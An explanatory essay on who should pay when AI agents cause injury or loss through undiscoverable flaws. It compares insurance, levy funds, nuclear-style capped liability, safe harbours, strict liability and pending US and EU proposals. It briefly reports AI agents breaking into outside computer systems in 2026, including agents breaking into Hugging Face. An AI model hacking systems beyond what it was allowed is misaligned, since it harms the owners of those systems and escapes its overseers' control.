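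Insurers encourage care by charging more to drivers with bad records, but insurance also makes accidents cheaper for the people who cause them, which economists call moral hazard. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that more widespread car insurance increased traffic deaths in American states between 1970 and 1998. They also estimated that no-fault laws, which limit the right to sue other drivers, raised deaths by about 6%, although a RAND study found no such effect. Compulsory insurance is therefore most likely to improve safety where the people it covers could not have paid for the harm they caused, as in the Texas oilfields.

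*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) expects motor insurance to cover autonomous vehicles generally, as in Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Under the Act, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, including an injured owner, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer avoids liability under the development risks defence by proving that nobody could have discovered the flaw, the victim still receives compensation, and the insurer bears the loss and spreads it across its customers.

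The same rule could cover household agents. At the earlier injury rate, injuries would cost $8 per household a year, so the premium would be about $12 if a third of it went on expenses and profit. But motor insurers have a century of accident records and millions of drivers who crash independently. An insurer of agents would have to guess the accident rate, and one flaw could affect all its customers at once.

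### A fund financed by a levy: vaccine injuries

In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the American market. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Its compensation fund draws on a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease that the vaccine prevents. The tax is included in the vaccine's price, so patients pay it, either directly or through whoever buys their vaccines.

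People injured by a vaccine must apply to the fund before they can sue the manufacturer, and they do not have to prove that anyone was careless. An official table lists injuries and the period in which each must appear. If an applicant's injury matches the table, the vaccine is presumed to have caused it. Other applicants have to prove that it did. The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, but the Act limits payments for pain and suffering to $250,000, with no adjustment for inflation. The fund also pays the legal fees of applicants who had a reasonable case but lost. It has paid out more than $5bn since 1988.

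The tax is the same whether a manufacturer is careful or not. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the Act bars all claims that a vaccine's design was defective. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that nobody would now make manufacturers improve their designs. The majority relied on other safeguards, including federal licensing and the monitoring of side effects. Manufacturers introduced a gentler whooping cough vaccine in the 1990s, so the loss of liability did not stop improvement, but a regulator decided what they could sell.

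AI has no regulator with comparable powers, so a flat levy would be riskier. Suppose two developers of equal size share a fund, and injuries cost $8 per household a year with one developer's agent and 80 cents with the other's. A flat levy would charge both $4.40 per household, so customers of the safer agent would pay $3.60 too much and customers of the other would pay $3.60 too little. The fund could vary the levy by risk, but it would need the accident data that insurers lack.

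A table of injuries would also be hard to write. Doctors know roughly which reactions a vaccine can cause and how soon they appear, but an AI agent's failures are more varied. It might lose someone's savings, order the wrong dose or misdirect a mower. Such a fund would work better for physical injuries from a few products than for all AI failures.

People injured by the newest products can get the weakest protection, as happened with Covid-19 vaccines. Because the vaccines were emergency products, claims went to a separate programme that has a one-year filing deadline and doesn't pay lawyers' fees or damages for pain and suffering. By mid-2025, people had filed more than 13,000 Covid claims, and only a few dozen had received any money.

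### Capped liability with public backing: nuclear power

Like AI now, nuclear power had no loss history in the 1950s, and a single accident could have bankrupted any electricity company. American insurers pooled their resources but could offer only $60m of cover per plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500m of government money and capped total liability at $560m. Congress meant the act to last ten years but has repeatedly renewed it, most recently until 2065.

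Reactor operators gradually took over the cost. Each site must now carry $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every American reactor must contribute up to about $166m per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16bn. Above that, Congress has promised to consider what further action is needed, so the public or the victims would bear the rest.

If an accident is serious enough, operators also give up defences based on their own lack of fault or on the victim's conduct, including assumption of risk. The scheme's main test was the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Insurers quickly paid evacuated families' living expenses, and eventually spent about $71m on claims and litigation. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the accident was not serious enough for operators to lose their defences. The courts dismissed the main claims for illness because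 the evidence did not show that radiation had caused it, so the size of the fund made no difference to those claimants.

A liability cap weakens the incentive to prevent the very worst accidents. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, argues that bankruptcy caps liability anyway. Trout proposes setting the cap well above what the company could pay and requiring insurance up to it. The 2011 Fukushima disaster supports the point about bankruptcy. Japanese law put no limit on the operator's liability, but the company could not have met the claims alone, and the state had to finance the compensation.

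The shared second layer also encourages the operators to watch one another, because each would pay for a rival's accident. After Three Mile Island they founded an institute that inspects and rates their plants.

This part of the scheme would be harder to copy in AI. The American nuclear industry divides the second layer among more than ninety reactors, and because all of them are licensed, the government can refuse to let an uninsured one operate. If five AI developers had to raise a similar sum, each would owe about $3bn. Companies that release their models for anyone to download might be outside the scheme. An accident serious enough to require money from the fund might also cut the revenue of every developer that had to pay into it.

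## Proposals for dividing the cost differently

Insurance and compensation funds spread a loss, but the law must first determine who owes it. Some proposals leave that question to the courts. Others protect developers that meet set standards, hold developers strictly liable, or change the rule as the technology matures. The household agent is a good test of each proposal, assuming that nobody could have discovered its flaw and that the developer can afford to pay.

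### Leaving it to the courts

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that tort, contract and criminal law can already deal with new technologies, and that special statutes often make things worse. Legislators cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology to write detailed rules for it. Large companies are better organised than the public, so they tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Rules also go out of date because agencies find them hard to amend. Dickinson would accept legal change that is "rare, modest, and general".

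Herbosch also thinks that AI agents need only targeted refinements to tort law. He would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which could matter a great deal because developers can seldom excuse such defects by pointing to the state of the art. If poor training data caused the household agent to mix up values, a judge who followed Herbosch could make the developer pay for a flaw that nobody could have found.

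Dean Ball warns in Hyperdimensional that judges and scholars built strict product liability largely without legislative votes, and could do the same for AI. He thinks defending the present rules is the riskiest course for developers.

Stanciuc reports that in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the Trump administration's preference for lawsuits over new rules, telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Existing law imposes less liability than that, since it often excuses a developer that was careful.

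The main objection is that courts are slow and poorly equipped. The AI Frontiers commentary warns that judges without technical expertise could steer AI development in unintended ways, and that a patchwork of state rules would burden small companies most. Courts also act only after somebody has been hurt. By the time a court ruled on the household agent, the developer might have replaced it several times.

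At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He also praised the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, as "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The common law can be slow to adapt, though, as the long life of the fellow-servant rule shows.

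Under current law, the user and the neighbour would usually bear the cost of their own injuries when the flaw was undiscoverable. The user could recover at most a few months' subscription fees for the lost savings.

### Protection for developers that meet a standard

A safe harbour protects companies from liability if they meet set conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls this approach a "carrot" in *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025). Companies that do not fear lawsuits can be more open about their practices, which makes the companies easier to govern. If that is right, a safe harbour would ease Ramakrishnan's worry that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

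Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers that publish technical information about their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use the models would still have to meet the ordinary standards of their profession. Congress had not passed the bill by 1 December 2025, when it was meant to take effect. California's SB 813 would instead have protected developers that complied with third-party standards.

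An Illinois bill, *SB3444*, would shield developers of "frontier models" from some liability if they are transparent about those models. It defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100m of computing. The protection would extend to some harms caused when a model acts with no meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. California, by contrast, stops developers from using an AI's autonomy as a defence. The small company that built the household agent on another company's model would probably not qualify for protection under the Illinois bill, but the model's supplier might.

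A safe harbour does little for victims of an undiscoverable flaw. No standard can require a test that nobody has invented, so the developer could meet every condition while the user and the neighbour paid for their own injuries. The result would be much the same as under a successful state-of-the-art defence, except that the developer would not have to prove what was knowable. Removing that burden would cut the cost of defending weak claims, which was DuPont's main expense in the implant litigation.

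Flaws are a harder problem when the test that could find them is not in the standard. If the standard omits the worthwhile $1m test from the earlier example, a fully protected developer has no reason to run it. The AI Frontiers commentary also warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies may produce paperwork without making their products safer.

Supporters can reply that standards can change as failures come to light, and that a developer that knew about a flaw and did nothing could lose protection. But that condition would again reward developers for not looking for flaws, unless it also covered flaws that reasonable testing would have found, in which case courts would still have to decide what was reasonable.

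Ball considers a more flexible version, in which companies or a standards body set best practices and companies that follow them are protected. A start-up with a better idea could ignore the practices and rely on its insurance. He is more interested in replacing most tort claims with contracts that AI systems would negotiate for each use. A developer might accept a lot of risk for a florist and much less for a hospital, in return for being shielded from tort claims. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance. Ball does not think this would be enough for catastrophic risks.

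This could work well for the home-services firm, which could negotiate cover before it sold the agent, but less well for the neighbour. A reader who replied to Ball's essay pointed out that bystanders have no contract with the developer, and that the terms they would accept depend on what tort law would otherwise give them. If the law gave the neighbour no claim, the developer would have no reason to offer any money. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but lawmakers would probably have to make that term compulsory. If it applied regardless of fault, it would in effect give the neighbour the protection of strict liability.

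### Strict liability, at least to outsiders

According to AI Frontiers, a Rhode Island bill, S0358, would make developers liable for injuries to people who were not using the system, if the AI's conduct would count as negligent or intentional in a human. The developer could be liable even if it had been very careful. If a claim required a particular state of mind, the court would presume that the AI had it, and the developer could try to rebut this.

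The court would then judge how the agent behaved rather than what its developer could have known. A human gardener who drove a mower over the property line and into the neighbour would probably be negligent, so the developer of an AI mower that did the same would pay, even if the flaw was undiscoverable. The comparison would be harder when no human does a similar job, or when the AI makes a mistake that a careful person might also make.

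The bill would not help the user with either the hospital stay or the lost savings. One reason to treat the user differently from the neighbour is that the user chose the agent and could have refused its terms. But the user had no better chance than the neighbour of discovering the flaw, so the distinction rests only on choice.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published two model bills in July 2026. Its *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) declares the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous, a legal category that already includes blasting. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted unexpectedly. The institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) explains that the bill would bar liability waivers and forced arbitration, and void contracts that shift the developer's liability to others. Victims would have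 six years to sue after discovering their injury. But the strict liability applies only to catastrophic harm, so it would not cover the neighbour's $80,000 injury.

The institute's *Product Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) is more relevant to everyday accidents. A frontier developer would count as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else had made substantial and unforeseeable changes to it, and the developer could not use a business contract to pass its liability to a smaller firm. Courts would look at human control mechanisms, safety protocols and testing before release when deciding whether a model was defective. An agent that did well on all of these could still have an undiscoverable flaw, so the neighbour might lose under this bill too.

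The usual objection to strict liability is that it would discourage innovation. LawAI, a legal think tank, accepts in a commentary that this is the strongest argument against it, but replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply is weaker when a product also benefits outsiders who pay nothing for it.

Limiting strict liability to outsiders reduces the cost. Paying the injured neighbours would cost $4 a year per subscription, which seems unlikely to make many useful products disappear. A rare flaw that caused thousands of injuries at once would be a more serious problem, because the developer could not collect the money in advance.

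### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed none of the main liability proposals by early December 2026. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. In the press release *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley asked why AI should be treated differently from a toy car that breaks and injures a child. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that Hawley's proposals would set back American AI and the economy.

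Interest in such proposals grew after AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026. In mid-September, senators were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft bill would also override state AI laws. A duty to take reasonable steps would not help someone injured by a flaw that no reasonable step would have revealed.

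On 30 September Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on rogue agents. Roll Call reports that his Republican colleagues mostly emphasised competition with China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed a set of commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the bill in detail.

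*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that in October Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. On 19 November three other members of the House announced a plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The plan probably led to the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that this draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and that most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

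| Proposal | When the developer would be liable | Who pays for the neighbour's injury if the flaw was undiscoverable |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Defective design, failure to warn, broken express warranty, or a dangerously defective product | Probably the developer, because the last ground applies despite "all possible care" |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill, October 2026 | An agent hacks a computer, and the developer lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known it could do so | The bill does not cover it |
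| CLAIM Act draft, October 2026 | Its agent harms someone, even if the developer took reasonable care | The developer |
| SAFE AI Act draft, late 2026 | Its model takes an unintended action against a third party | The developer, unless the final text lets it plead reasonable care |

Under the AI LEAD Act, the subscriber would count as a deployer, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines as anyone who uses an AI system for their own personal or commercial purposes. According to *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent. A subscriber who had tampered with the mower's settings might therefore have to pay the neighbour if the developer went bankrupt.

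The Act would also apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. That would help people already injured by early AI products. But it would make developers liable for risks they had priced under different rules, and it could not make products they had already sold any safer.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested his own liability rule after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), it would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a rule might have helped Hugging Face, but it would not help the neighbour, because a household agent that misreads a boundary has not carried out a cyberattack.

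### Europe's withdrawn directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help claimants who sued for fault under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. Claimants would still have had to show fault, so the directive would not have made anyone pay for an undiscoverable flaw. In *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Fernandez, writing for the Future of Life Institute, proposed going further by imposing strict liability on providers of general-purpose AI.

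The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The withdrawal may hurt the user who lost their savings the most, because the proposal would have made fault easier to prove in countries whose law allows claims for pure economic loss.

On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament split over whether to bring the rules back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called their withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". She wants an act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provides a full set of rules.

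Van Sparrentak's comparison is fair for failures that developers know how to prevent, as engineers do with chargers. It does not settle who should pay when nobody knew of the danger. The comparison also supports stricter liability than the old directive offered, since the maker of a defective charger is liable without proof of fault.

Kokalari's answer does not address compensation for victims. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the AI Act, but the fine does not pay their hospital bills. The case for new rules is strongest for systems that companies are still testing, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover them. In his interview with Jahangir, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that people and businesses in Europe are not fully protected when large companies' experiments cause harm. He also noted that Axel Voss, a German centre-right politician, has talked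 about gaps in the law, so the split does not follow party lines exactly.

### Rules that change as the technology matures

Nobody knows how long the reasons for protecting AI developers, or for charging them more, will last. One answer is a rule that changes over time, either protecting developers at first and becoming stricter later, or starting strict and then relaxing.

Supporters of a young industry usually want it protected at first. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a shorter version by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. These proposals concerned state AI laws generally, but a temporary shield from lawsuits could work in the same way. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, it can be better to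 make expert users liable while a tool is mediocre and its developer liable once it is reliable, which gives some support for changing the rules over time.

Aviation law went in the opposite direction. In the 1920s many American states made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground. As flying became common and safer, most of those states returned to negligence. The reasoning was that people on the ground needed the most protection when the danger was new and few people flew. Fletcher's argument about unequal risks leads to the same order for AI agents, with strict liability first and negligence later.

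If the rule protects developers first, the household agent's early victims pay for their own injuries and later ones can recover compensation. If the rule starts strict, the developer compensates the early victims. After the rule loosens, people injured by an undiscoverable flaw would bear the loss, but fewer such flaws should remain.

#### Deciding that the early period is over

A fixed date is the simplest measure because nobody has to judge whether the technology is mature, but the date itself is a guess. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling roughly every four months, as Trout and colleagues estimate, it would increase roughly 500-fold during a three-year rule, and the agents at the end would have little in common with those at the start.

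Lawmakers could instead use the accident record to judge when a technology has matured, but they would have to decide what counts as one technology. If each new version counted separately, a developer that released one every few months would always be in its early period. If all AI counted as one technology, a new kind of agent would be treated as mature because chatbots were. Insurers' willingness to sell cover could also be a misleading sign of maturity, because the danger of one flaw affecting all their customers might keep insurers away long after the risks were well understood.

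Who sets the rule also matters. A legislature can change it openly, but companies can lobby for an extension, and Congress has repeatedly renewed the nuclear liability scheme, which was supposed to be temporary. An agency would know more but might be slow, as Dickinson warns. A court would decide only after an accident, so developers and users would not know in advance which rule applied.

Companies would probably try to delay the end of a protective period. At the household agent's earlier injury rate, each extra year of protection would be worth $800,000 to its developer. Each victim has much more at stake, but most do not yet know they will be victims. The developer would also have a reason to keep accidents quiet, or to argue that each new version made its product immature again.

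Starting with strict liability would reverse part of this incentive. The developer would save the $800,000 by showing that the technology was mature, so it would want to collect and publish evidence of safety. It might still hide bad results, but victims' claims would give regulators an accident record independent of the developer. Under a protective rule, many victims would not bother to file claims, and the evidence needed to end the period might never appear.

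The protection that the European development risks defence gives developers ends separately for each flaw, so nobody has to declare that AI as a whole is mature. Releasing a new version does not renew the protection for a kind of failure that researchers have already described. Developers can prolong it by keeping their research private, which is a good reason to pair the defence with compulsory incident reports. On 9 October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, according to Stanciuc, but an instruction of that kind does not give victims a right to compensation.
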